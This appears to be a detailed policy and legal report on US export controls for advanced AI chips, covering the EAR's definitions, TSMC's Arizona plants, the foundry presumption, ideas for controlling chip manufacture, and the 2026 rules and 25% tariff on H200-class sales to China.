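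The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule gave the advanced computing rule its worldwide scope, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It also applied the same logic to model weights. BIS in effect treated a data centre full of controlled chips as a plant, and the weights of a model trained there as the plant's product. If an Indian company had trained a large enough model in India on Nvidia chips, the weights would have been subject to US export rules.

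BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months, during which exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule removed the provision on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). After that, the rules still applied to chips worldwide but covered less of what people make with them.

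### Export, reexport and transfer

Being subject to the EAR has few practical consequences for a chip that stays where it is, because the licence requirements apply to exports, reexports and transfers (in-country). BIS defines all three broadly.

An export can happen "in any manner", so carrying a chip abroad in a suitcase counts, just as shipping a container of chips does. If the goods pass through other countries, BIS treats the shipment as an export to the final destination. An exporter who sends servers to Shanghai through Singapore has exported them to China, even if the first airway bill lists Singapore as the destination.

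Reexport is the usual term for the sale of Taiwan-made AI chips to the rest of Asia, even though the chips have never been in the United States.

If a data centre in Johor sells its servers to another company in Kuala Lumpur, it has made a transfer (in-country). A change in what the chips are used for also counts as a transfer, even if they stay in the same rack under the same owner. BIS relied on this in November 2026. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer that needs authorisation.

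A deemed export happens when somebody in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, even if nothing is shipped. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip design company in California shows controlled design files to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, it has exported them to China. If the engineer was born in China but is now a Canadian citizen, the company has exported them to Canada. Talking about the technology can count as a release, and so can letting a visitor inspect equipment closely enough to learn the technology.

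Deemed exports concern knowledge, not hardware. A Chinese citizen can install H200s in a Texas data centre without anyone making a deemed export, as long as the work does not reveal controlled technology. The definition also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs but people cannot easily read.

American readers may misread "in-country", which means within a foreign country. The regulations have no equivalent category for the United States. Suppose a server maker in Phoenix sells a rack of Nvidia's best chips to a company in Dallas. The sale is not an export because the rack does not leave the United States, not a reexport because the rack does not travel between two foreign countries, and not a transfer (in-country) because the rack does not change hands within a foreign country. BIS also states that moving items among the states, the District of Columbia,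 Puerto Rico and other US territories is none of the three. The rack is subject to the EAR throughout, but nobody needs an export licence.

A shipment into the United States from abroad also falls outside the definitions, because a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. Customs law applies to the shipment, but BIS does not license it.

The rules also cover software keys, the codes that unlock a product or renew the right to use it. BIS classifies a key under the same entry as the hardware it unlocks. If a customer buys a server legally and BIS later adds the customer to the Entity List, the supplier needs a licence to send a renewal key, even though the server is already in the customer's building. Most AI chips run without such keys, but the provision lets BIS control the continued use of some hardware after export, which it can otherwise do only through inspections and threats.

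### Chips from Arizona

TSMC announced its Phoenix project in 2020 as a $12 billion plant. The plan has since grown to $65 billion, to $165 billion in March 2025 and to $265 billion in July 2026, and now consists of ten fabrication plants, two packaging plants and a research centre. In November 2024 the Biden administration finalised an award to TSMC of up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) reports that President Trump attended the groundbreaking for the fifth phase on 4 December 2026.

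Most of this is still a plan. One plant has made chips in volume since the last quarter of 2024, using N4, a process in the same family as the one behind the H100. The second building is complete, and TSMC is installing machines there. It aims to begin volume production with a more advanced 3-nanometre process in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) and Trading Center's Italian report *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). The third plant, for still finer processes, should follow by the end of the decade. TSMC has given no construction timetable for the newest $100 billion and says the pace will depend on demand, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026).

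The output figures customers gave at the December ceremony are large, but they do not include AI chips. Apple's Tim Cook expected more than 100 million Arizona-made chips for Apple products in 2026. AMD's Lisa Su said her company had shipped millions of EPYC processors, which are general-purpose server chips, from the site. Trading Center points out that the two numbers cover different products and periods, so adding them would not give the plant's annual production.

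AI chip production began in Arizona in October 2025, when TSMC produced its first Blackwell there. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that includes the B300. As Jacobs explained in *TSMC produces first Nvidia Blackwell GPU in the US*, the plant could make the die but not finish the chip. Each Blackwell needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and TSMC joined them only in Taiwan, using a packaging method called CoWoS, so it flew the Phoenix wafers there.

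Packaging in Arizona is still more than a year away. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a $7 billion site near TSMC's. It expects to finish the site in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. TSMC plans to have its own CoWoS capacity there by 2029, a senior executive told reporters in April 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠* from 聯合新聞網.

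The table follows one Blackwell die from Phoenix to three possible buyers. TSMC fabricates the die in Arizona and packages it in Taiwan, and the chip then returns to the United States, where a manufacturer builds it into a server. The table also follows an identical chip that stays in Taiwan until someone sells the finished server. Both chips are subject to the EAR at every step. Here, "regulated" means that a step counts as an export, a reexport or a transfer (in-country).

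| Step | Arizona die: regulated? | Arizona die: licence? | Wholly Taiwan-made: regulated? | Wholly Taiwan-made: licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC fabricates the die | No | No | No | No |
| The die goes to a packaging plant in Taiwan | Yes, export | No, if BIS accepts the designer | No, it stays in Taiwan with TSMC | No |
| TSMC packages the die with memory | No | No | No | No |
| The chip goes to a server maker | No, it enters the United States (import tariffs are a separate matter) | No | Yes, transfer (in-country), if the end user changes | No, if BIS accepts the designer |
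| The manufacturer assembles the server | No | No | No | No |
| (a) Sale to a data centre in Texas | No | No | No, it enters the United States | No |
| (b) Sale to a data centre in Malaysia | Yes, export | Yes, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States | Yes, reexport | Yes, with the same exception |
| (c) Sale to a Chinese company in Shanghai | Yes, export | Yes, with a presumption of denial | Yes, reexport | Yes, with a presumption of denial |

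The condition about the designer comes from a separate presumption for foundries and packaging companies, under which an advanced chip counts as a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The table assumes that BIS has approved the designer, as one would expect for Nvidia. The presumption of denial in the last row applies because a Blackwell chip such as the B300, at roughly 56,000 TPP, is far above the 21,000 limit for the easier review that BIS introduced in January 2026. An H200 would get case-by-case review instead, wherever TSMC made it.

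In the last three rows, the place of manufacture changes only the legal name of the movement. A sale to Malaysia is an export from Phoenix and a reexport from Taiwan, but the licence requirement is the same. For the Chinese company, the buyer's address matters less than it may seem, because BIS requires a licence for shipments "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country. Holland & Knight notes that BIS reads this to include deals in which such a company is the direct or indirect purchaser, even if the chips go somewhere else.

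As the second row shows, fabricating a chip in the US currently adds a regulated movement if the chip ends up in Texas. The Arizona die is exported for packaging, whereas the Taiwan-made chip reaches the same data centre without any export, reexport or change of user that needs BIS's permission. The flight to Taiwan needs no licence, so Nvidia only has to do paperwork. That paperwork will no longer be needed once Amkor and TSMC open their packaging plants. By 2029 a company could fabricate, package, assemble, sell and use an AI chip within Arizona without involving BIS's licensing office.

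A chip made from an American die is subject to the EAR whether it is packaged in Phoenix or Taiwan. If it is packaged in Taiwan, Nvidia's design technology and the machines in the packaging plant are each enough to bring it under the direct product rule, which applies worldwide. BIS therefore doesn't need to settle whether packaging in Taiwan turns the die into a foreign product, which lawyers could dispute. If the finished chip keeps its US origin, the origin route also applies. If it doesn't, the content route may still apply, but that depends on how the bare die is valued. The die could fall below 25% of the chip's value, since the chip sells for many times what it costs to make. A chip that has stayed in the United States is subject to the EAR on simpler grounds, which no foreign government is likely to dispute.

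### Chips made in China

The direct product rule also reaches chips that Chinese companies design, make and sell to one another. In May 2025 BIS warned in guidance that using Chinese advanced computing chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, "risks violating" the EAR, and it advised companies to confirm with the supplier beforehand that all the required authorisations were in place, according to Mondaq. An Ascend 950, with a TPP of about 8,000, is above the threshold for the control list. If SMIC made it with machines derived from listed US technology, it is subject to the EAR even in China, because the rule applies to any destination. Huawei's sale of the chip to a data centre in Shenzhen is then a transfer (in-country) in a D:5 country, which needs a US licence. The older 910C raises the same problem for a different reason, since analysts found TSMC dies inside it. The regulations also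 forbid anyone to buy, use or service an item knowing that it was supplied in violation of the rules, so the customer is at risk too. BIS did not declare every use a violation, and a buyer can seldom find out which machines made a particular chip. A Chinese company to which BIS already refuses Nvidia's chips has little reason to heed the guidance. It matters more to a cloud company in Malaysia or the Gulf that is considering Ascend chips but also wants to keep buying from Nvidia.

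## Controlling who makes chips and controlling who receives them

BIS cannot forbid Huawei to make Ascend chips. It can keep American machines out of the plant and make the finished chips risky to buy, but both measures regulate who receives the machines or chips.

A manufacture control determines who may produce an item, how many they may produce and under what supervision. A transfer control determines who may receive the item. If a company needs permission to make an item that will never leave its own warehouse, the law controls manufacture.

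No federal agency licenses the fabrication of AI chips in the United States, limits how many a plant may make or sets a maximum performance. Chip plants need building and environmental permits, as other factories do, but TSMC could make and stockpile Nvidia's best dies in Phoenix without asking BIS. BIS probably could not require a licence for fabrication on its own. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) describes the agency's main power under the 2018 Act as "the regulation of exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)".

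### Restricting manufacture abroad

The United States limits chipmaking in China by restricting what Chinese plants receive, above all lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light, whose longer wavelength prints coarser patterns. A chipmaker can still get fine features from them by exposing the same layer two to four times, a technique called multi-patterning. By 2022, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made this way. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites an estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent,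 with as few as 20% of the chips usable.

Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the immersion lithography machines that ASML shipped in 2024. These are the most capable type of deep ultraviolet machine, and each can make up to 2.4 million exposures a year. They estimate that a 7-nanometre wafer needs roughly 100 exposures, so the 90 machines could process about two million wafers a year if they never stopped. That is nearly three times SemiAnalysis' estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026. Even allowing generously for stoppages, lithography machines do not look like the tightest limit on Chinese output at present, and refusing to sell more of them would mainly affect output in later years.

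BIS also restricts what US persons may do. According to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*, the October 2022 limits extend to supporting Chinese plants that make certain advanced chips. An American engineer therefore needs a licence to repair a Japanese machine in such a plant, even with Japanese parts, but not to do the same repair in Phoenix.

Foreign owners of plants in China face a control that comes closer to a production limit. Samsung and SK Hynix had standing permission to bring American equipment into their Chinese plants, as did a plant in Dalian that Intel used to own. BIS withdrew that permission at the end of 2025, and a notice from BIS (2026) introduced a "Fab License" in its place. When it announced the withdrawal, BIS said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology.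 This is formally a transfer control, since it applies to machines and parts crossing a border, but in effect it caps a foreign factory's capacity.

Controls on chipmaking equipment work only if the other countries that make it cooperate. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal agreement in January 2023, but the Dutch government did not extend its licensing to some of the relevant machines until September 2024, and Chinese companies stockpiled them in the meantime. To address this problem, a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), would give US officials a set period to negotiate matching controls with allies. If the talks failed, the administration would have to apply American controls directly to the allies' companies. As introduced, the bill also banned those companies from servicing the restricted machines already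 in China.

Eastland reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package, which still had to pass. They had softened the servicing ban, so that ASML would need US permission for such work. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does it on site. The change would therefore leave officials with considerable influence, because they would decide on servicing licences repeatedly for as long as a plant runs, whereas a sale needs only one decision. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that the Dutch would resent such pressure. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, and a Chinese plant that loses its foreign technicians has a strong reason to train its own.

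### The foundry presumption

A Chinese chip designer does not need a Chinese plant if a foundry abroad will make its chips. The foundry can refuse to make controlled chips only if it knows what it is making. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS later found several weaknesses in this advice. Chips with fewer transistors could exceed the control threshold. A customer could order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts could also prevent foundries from examining a customer's design files, so the foundries relied on what the customer told them. In 2024 investigators found that dies TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo matched one in a Huawei AI processor.

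In January 2025 the Bureau therefore based a new rule on a chip's manufacturing process and number of transistors, which the companies making and packaging the chip can check for themselves. The rule applies when a foundry or packaging company wants to export, reexport or transfer a chip.

1. The company checks how the chip was made. The presumption covers logic chips, which process data instead of storing it, if they come from the "16/14 nanometer" generation of processes or a finer one. According to the law firm WSGR, it also covers logic chips with non-planar transistors, whose channels rise above the surface of the silicon.
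2. The company must presume that such a chip is a data-centre AI chip under paragraph a of entry 3A090, even if the customer says that it is for a phone.
3. The company can overcome the presumption with evidence from a source that BIS trusts.
4. If it cannot, it needs a licence to ship the chip.

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways to overcome the presumption under the original rule. A designer that BIS had approved or authorised could attest that the chip fell below the performance threshold. A foundry that packaged the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, could confirm that the chip had few enough transistors, as could an approved packaging company. The basic limit was 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

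BIS approves chip designers by name after several agencies have examined their ownership and compliance record. Its first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Other designers are authorised if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or a country that BIS treats as a close partner, have no parent company in Macau or a D:5 country, and let the foundry send BIS details of their business and chips. From the end of December 2026, a designer must also have applied for approval to be authorised, and its authorised status then lasts only 180 days. Companies with a parent in a D:5 country can be neither approved nor authorised, because BIS believes they might face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries.

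Until November 2026, TSMC could make a chip for a Chinese designer if it confirmed that the transistor count fell below the limits. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the new rule ended this. Foundries and packaging companies may no longer rely on transistor counts if the designer or its ultimate parent is in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or one of three groups of countries to which BIS already restricted AI chips. BIS must have approved or authorised such a designer. Companies can still rely on the count for a German designer.

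The November rule also changed the licence requirement behind the presumption. In 2025 the worldwide requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS soon stopped enforcing that rule, so a foundry could argue that some of its own obligations had lapsed too. BIS has now added a separate requirement that applies to every destination and depends on who designed the chip. If a chip counts as a controlled AI chip and its designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs a licence to ship it even to Japan.

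TSMC reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed people, says TSMC halted affected Chinese orders on processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. Chinese designers could generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect. If so, relying on the transistor count had left a gap, although Reuters could not verify how those designers had arranged their orders.

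The narrower rule also affects companies that have nothing to do with China or AI. A source quoted by Nikkei Asia, and cited in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), said the rule covered processors for smartphones and self-driving cars and would delay shipments to start-ups in many Asian countries. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot become authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption. BIS expected the extra months it allowed for applications in 2026 to add only about 20 approved designers.

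### Orders placed with a plant in Arizona

The presumption applies to foundries in the United States only when they ship a chip out of the country. Suppose an Israeli start-up that is neither an approved nor an authorised designer orders an AI chip from TSMC's Phoenix plant. TSMC can fabricate the dies without a licence but needs one to fly them to Taiwan for packaging. The rule therefore affects orders in Arizona for as long as the final packaging happens in Taiwan.

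Once a company can package AI chips in Arizona, the Israeli start-up could have its chip made there and sell it to a data centre in Texas without anyone exporting anything. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) likewise notes that the November rule does not by its terms reach chips installed in US data centres. The American subsidiary of a Chinese designer could in principle do the same as the start-up, but would have difficulty in practice. TSMC's new guidance covers orders placed through American subsidiaries and intermediaries, and showing controlled process technology to the subsidiary's Chinese engineers would be a deemed export. TSMC can also decline the order, and is likely to if accepting it might damage its relationship with BIS.

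### Conditions attached to subsidies

The closest thing in US law to a control on chip manufacturing is a clause in subsidy contracts, and it applies to plants outside the United States. A company that accepts money under the CHIPS and Science Act must agree not to materially expand its chipmaking in China or other countries of concern for ten years. The Commerce Department's 2023 rule set the limit at 5% of capacity for advanced plants and 10% for existing plants that make older types of chip. A company may build a new plant for older chips in one of these countries only if at least 85% of the output goes into products for that country's own market. Commerce can recover the whole award if a company breaks the agreement. Recipients also accept limits on joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign organisations.

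This clause restricts production itself, so a subsidised company that doubled an advanced plant in Nanjing would be in breach even if none of the extra chips left the building. But the limit applies only to companies that accepted the subsidy, and it doesn't cover what they make in Arizona. Commerce pays the subsidy there in instalments as the company reaches construction and production milestones, so its conditions encourage the company to make more chips.

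### Arms makers, nuclear plants and nerve agents

American law controls manufacture in other fields. The mildest example is the registration of arms manufacturers. Under the Arms Export Control Act, anyone in the business of making defence articles in the United States must register with the State Department and pay an annual fee, even if they never export. The purpose stated in the regulations is to give the government "necessary information on who is involved". Registration covers companies rather than individual weapons, and it does not limit output. Registered companies must keep records for five years, which State Department and customs officials may inspect, and must give notice before selling the business to a foreign buyer.

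Congress first required arms makers to register in 1935, through the Neutrality Act, while a Senate committee was investigating whether they had profited from drawing the country into the First World War. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, firearms manufacturers must also have a licence, put a serial number on each gun and report their annual production to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which can inspect their premises. Congress wanted police to be able to trace a gun from a crime scene back through the dealer to the factory.

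Control of nuclear facilities is much stricter. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it illegal to "manufacture, produce, transfer, acquire, possess, use, import, or export" a reactor or a plant that produces fissile material without a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts plutonium and enriched uranium by weight. Operators record what enters and leaves, take physical stock at intervals and must explain any difference. The Commission stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power station, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect civilian sites that it selects from a list the US government provides.

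This system exists because of physical dangers. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and a reactor accident can harm people who never dealt with the operator. In 1946 Congress made the government the sole owner of fissile material. Licensing began as a relaxation of government control, when the 1954 Act let private companies into the industry.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, limits quantities directly. It bans chemical weapons but allows each member country to hold up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin and VX, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against attack. Most production for protective purposes must take place in one small government-approved facility, and the treaty limits the size of its reaction vessels. Other approved sites may make no more than 10 kilograms a year. Countries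 declare their production annually to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors.

Governments wanted limits on the production of chemical weapons because a ban on their use had failed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited chemical warfare but let countries make and store the weapons, and Iraq used them against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. In the United States, BIS collects the declarations from private companies and accompanies the international inspectors. The agency that licenses chip exports therefore already runs a production reporting system for another industry, under a separate law.

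### A manufacture control for AI chips

A control on making AI chips would need its own legal basis. Lawyers already doubt that the 2018 Act covers everything in the November 2026 rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS supported a bill to give it power over remote access to chips, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, and then acted after the bill failed to become law. A licence to fabricate chips in Phoenix would be even further removed from exports, though Congress could create one, as it did for reactors. Requiring foundries to report production would need less legal authority. In 2024 BIS used a power in the Defense Production Act of 1950 to survey American companies about their use of older chips, and a similar survey could ask foundries for production figures, provided Congress keeps renewing the power.

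Officials would also have to decide what to count. A foundry knows how many wafers it has processed and how many dies passed testing, and the packaging company knows how many finished chips it has shipped. If a foundry processes 1,000 wafers with room for 60 dies each, and 40,000 of the 60,000 dies work, the packaging company should be able to account for 40,000 dies as finished chips, scrap or stock. This resembles nuclear accounting but is easier, because dies can be counted individually, while nuclear facilities have to estimate how much material has stuck to the inside of pipes.

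Officials would need to track chips individually, as with guns, because totals alone would be too crude. BIS's new limit on rented compute equals about 758 H100s, by National Law Review's calculation, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. An error of 0.1% in the annual count could hide 30 clusters of that size. Nvidia already gives its data-centre processors serial numbers, so the additional work would be to link each number to a batch of dies and a buyer.

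Foundries must already tell BIS every quarter which controlled chips they have supplied for authorised designers, with product names and quantities. They need not do so for approved designers, so the rule gives BIS figures for small firms but none for Nvidia. The reports also cover only exports, reexports and transfers. If companies come to make, package and sell AI chips entirely within the United States, BIS will have a firmer legal basis for requesting figures from TSMC's plants in Taiwan than from those in Arizona.

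The best argument for counting chips at the plant is that few plants can make competitive AI chips, whereas buyers are numerous and can hide behind shell companies. A register of every chip would give investigators a starting point when one turns up in the wrong country. It would also show officials how much compute exists at home, which export records cannot. Some proposals for an international treaty on AI would monitor chip plants for this reason. The register would not show where a chip is now or what its owner is doing with it. It would not have exposed Sophgo either, because TSMC knew how many dies it had made but not the truth about its customer. The foundry presumption addresses that problem more directly than a count would.

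A limit on the number of chips is much harder to defend than a register. Unlike sarin, which has almost no peaceful use, an H100 has thousands. The harm that US officials fear comes from large numbers of chips in particular hands, so a limit on total output would fall mostly on hospitals, banks and other harmless users. It would also contradict the policy of paying TSMC to build more plants. If the limit applied only to plants in the United States, it would push production back to Taiwan. If BIS extended it abroad through the direct product rule, it would give foreign foundries another reason to replace American machines. A limit would make sense only to someone who thinks large AI systems are dangerous whoever builds them. Even then, a government could regulate data centres instead, since they are as easy to find as the plants and are where those systems are trained and run.

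The case for a register depends mainly on how much of a burden it would be. Companies would object to disclosing their output and customers, which are commercial secrets, and if the threshold stayed at 4,800 TPP, the register would cover more ordinary products each year. But gun makers have a similar duty, and foundries already trace their wafers in detail to find defects. Most of the burden would come after the first sale, because the register would also have to record resales to keep track of chips.

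## Selling to China: US supply conditions, testing and the 25% tariff

Under the rule of 15 January 2026, BIS reviews applications to export H200-class chips to China case by case only if the exporter certifies several facts about the chip, the exporter's American customers and the Chinese buyer. Without these certifications, the old presumption of denial applies. BIS and the other reviewing agencies can still deny an application that includes them.

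### What the exporter must certify

The H200 falls well below the ceilings of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X, the other example given by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), comes close to the TPP ceiling. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, this excludes chips designed only for export. A new China-only model like the H800 or H20 would therefore not qualify, even if it were slower than the H200.

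The exporter must then show that its sales to China will not take chips away from American buyers. The Chinese order may not delay any existing or new order from a customer who will use the chips in the United States, allowing for normal lead times. This condition covers all the exporter's advanced chips, so an H200 sale to Shanghai may not delay a Blackwell delivery in Texas. The Chinese order also may not use foundry capacity anywhere in the world that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for American users.

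The foundry condition is very hard to meet if read literally. TSMC makes Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, on the same family of processes as Blackwell chips. During a shortage, almost any wafer of H200s could have been a wafer of Blackwells for an American data centre. Morgan Lewis suggests that exporters schedule American orders first or use spare capacity, and keep production forecasts as proof. BIS later approved several hundred thousand chips, so it either accepted less than the literal reading requires or believed that the chips would come from capacity nobody else wanted. The rule has no separate condition on high-bandwidth memory, but a memory shortage that delayed American orders would breach the condition on delays.

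Exports of a chip to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of what customers in the United States have received for domestic use. If American customers have received 400,000 H200s, the cap is 200,000, or a third of the combined 600,000. BIS's explanation of the rule expresses the cap in shipments, but the binding text uses total TPP. The result is the same for identical chips. At 15,832 TPP each, the 400,000 American H200s total about 6.3 billion TPP, and half of that equals 200,000 H200s.

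The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application, so China's allowance grows while Americans keep buying the model and stops growing when they move to a newer one. Chips that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Frankfurt do not raise it. American buyers also have the Blackwells that BIS refuses to China, so the cap leaves a much wider gap in total compute than two to one. But the cap is not based on how much compute a weapons programme would need. A small part of a 200,000-chip allowance would be ample for any laboratory that obtained it.

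BIS's security conditions rely largely on promises about the buyer. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that nobody on the Entity List is a party to the sale. It also submits the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers, a description of the site's physical security, and a list of any remote users from China, Russia and six other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's approval to share the weights of models trained on them with anyone not named in the application. BIS says it will routinely check the certificates, but its past difficulties with inspections in China raise doubts about how much it can check there.

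Finally, a laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must be headquartered there, with no controlling parent from Macau or a D:5 country and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample from each batch, and then certifies that the chips' computing power, memory and links to other chips do not exceed the figures in the application. The test could catch a company that shipped faster chips under an H200 label, but it gives officials no information about the buyer.

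### Why the chips must pass through the United States

Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS keeps the presumption of denial for shipments from anywhere else. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so BIS would almost certainly refuse a licence to ship the chips directly from there to China, but it might grant one if they went to an American laboratory first. Chips fabricated and packaged in Arizona would already be in the United States and would not need that extra shipment.

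The presumption of denial also remains for Chinese companies' operations outside China. BIS may let a Shanghai company install H200s in Shanghai but will presumptively refuse them to its subsidiary in Singapore, where American officials could probably inspect the chips more easily. This makes little sense as a way to prevent military use, but it does keep exporters from routing Chinese orders through third countries, where BIS has had trouble identifying the real buyer.

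### The 25% tariff

A Taiwan-made chip that enters the United States for testing is an import, and importers have had to pay a 25% tariff on chips of this class since the day the rule took effect. President Trump said in August 2025 that the government would take a 15% cut of licensed chip sales to China, and he later tied approval of the H200 to a 25% fee, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). On 14 January 2026 he imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips*, the tariff is meant to encourage domestic production and reduce reliance on foreign suppliers.

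The tariff covers a narrower range of chips than the licensing rule. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, it applies to chips in either of two bands, and to products that contain them:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, which fits the H200;
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with a memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200, which fits the MI325X.

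An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, but its memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes a second puts it outside both tariff bands. On these figures, Nvidia could send H100s to China through an American laboratory, under the same licence review, and pay no tariff.

Importers do not pay the tariff if the chips are for American data centres, research, start-ups, public agencies, consumer products or civilian industry, or for repairs in the United States. The Commerce Secretary can add other uses. White & Case notes that the instructions did not specify what proof of use an importer must keep.

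Suppose a chip in the H200's band has a customs value of $30,000. If TSMC fabricates and packages it in Taiwan and the importer installs it in a Texas data centre, the duty is zero. If the chip is going to Shanghai, the importer owes $7,500 when it arrives in the United States for testing. Nvidia can add that to the price, so that the Chinese buyer pays $37,500, or hold the price at $30,000 and keep $22,500. If a company fabricates, packages and tests the chip wholly in the United States, no tariff applies because nobody imports it, but the exporter still needs the licence and the laboratory's certificate.

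Exporters can often reclaim import duty on goods they re-export, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation does not allow it for this tariff. Testing the chips in a foreign trade zone and re-exporting them from there does not appear to avoid the tariff either, because BIS requires the test to take place in the "customs territory" of the United States, and the zones are outside that territory for duty purposes.

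The duty gives Nvidia a reason to make its China-bound chips in the United States, but Fritz (2026) pointed out in *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax* that no American plant could do so in January 2026. BIS's foundry condition also discourages this, because American customers want the advanced wafers from Phoenix, and an exporter that used them for Chinese orders would risk breaching its own certificate.

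The duty on a chip with an Arizona die and Taiwanese packaging is unclear. The finished chip would return to the United States as an import, and no exemption for domestic use would apply if it were bound for China. Chapter 98 of the US tariff schedule has a provision for American components assembled abroad, which normally deducts their value before the duty is calculated. White & Case notes that goods entered under Chapter 98 keep its benefits, except for metal articles processed abroad, which fall under a different provision and are taxed on their full value. Whether joining a die to stacks of memory counts as assembly is an open question.

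The answer may not matter much to Nvidia's costs. If the die accounts for $3,000 of the $30,000, the duty would be $6,750 with the deduction and $7,500 without it. Packaging the chips in the United States would save far more than fabricating the dies there. For now the case is hypothetical, because the AI chips TSMC is known to have made in Arizona are Blackwells, which are too powerful for case-by-case review.

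### Is the arrangement legal?

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes three legal grounds for disputing the arrangement, without taking a side.

One legal question is whether Section 232 authorises the tariff. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a president may use Section 232 to charge fees on imports, and in February 2026 it described the law as one that authorises duties. But a tariff that exempts most or all domestic uses does little to reduce imports. The China-bound chips enter the country only because BIS requires them to be tested there, so critics can say that the government is "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". Trump had also announced a similar deal months before the Commerce Department finished the investigation behind the tariff. Defenders reply that the tariff might still catch some chips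 for domestic use, and that companies can avoid it by manufacturing in the United States, which the investigation was meant to encourage. Courts have usually deferred to presidents on such tariffs, though a 2024 Supreme Court decision may have made them less likely to do so.

The Export Control Reform Act raises a separate problem for the tariff, because it forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. Opponents say the ban covers a fee collected under another statute if its purpose is to charge for the licence, and they can point out that the tariff and the licensing rule appeared within a day of each other. The government can answer that the tariff does not apply to every licensed export, since a US-made chip could go to China under the same kind of licence without incurring it. No court appears to have interpreted the ban.

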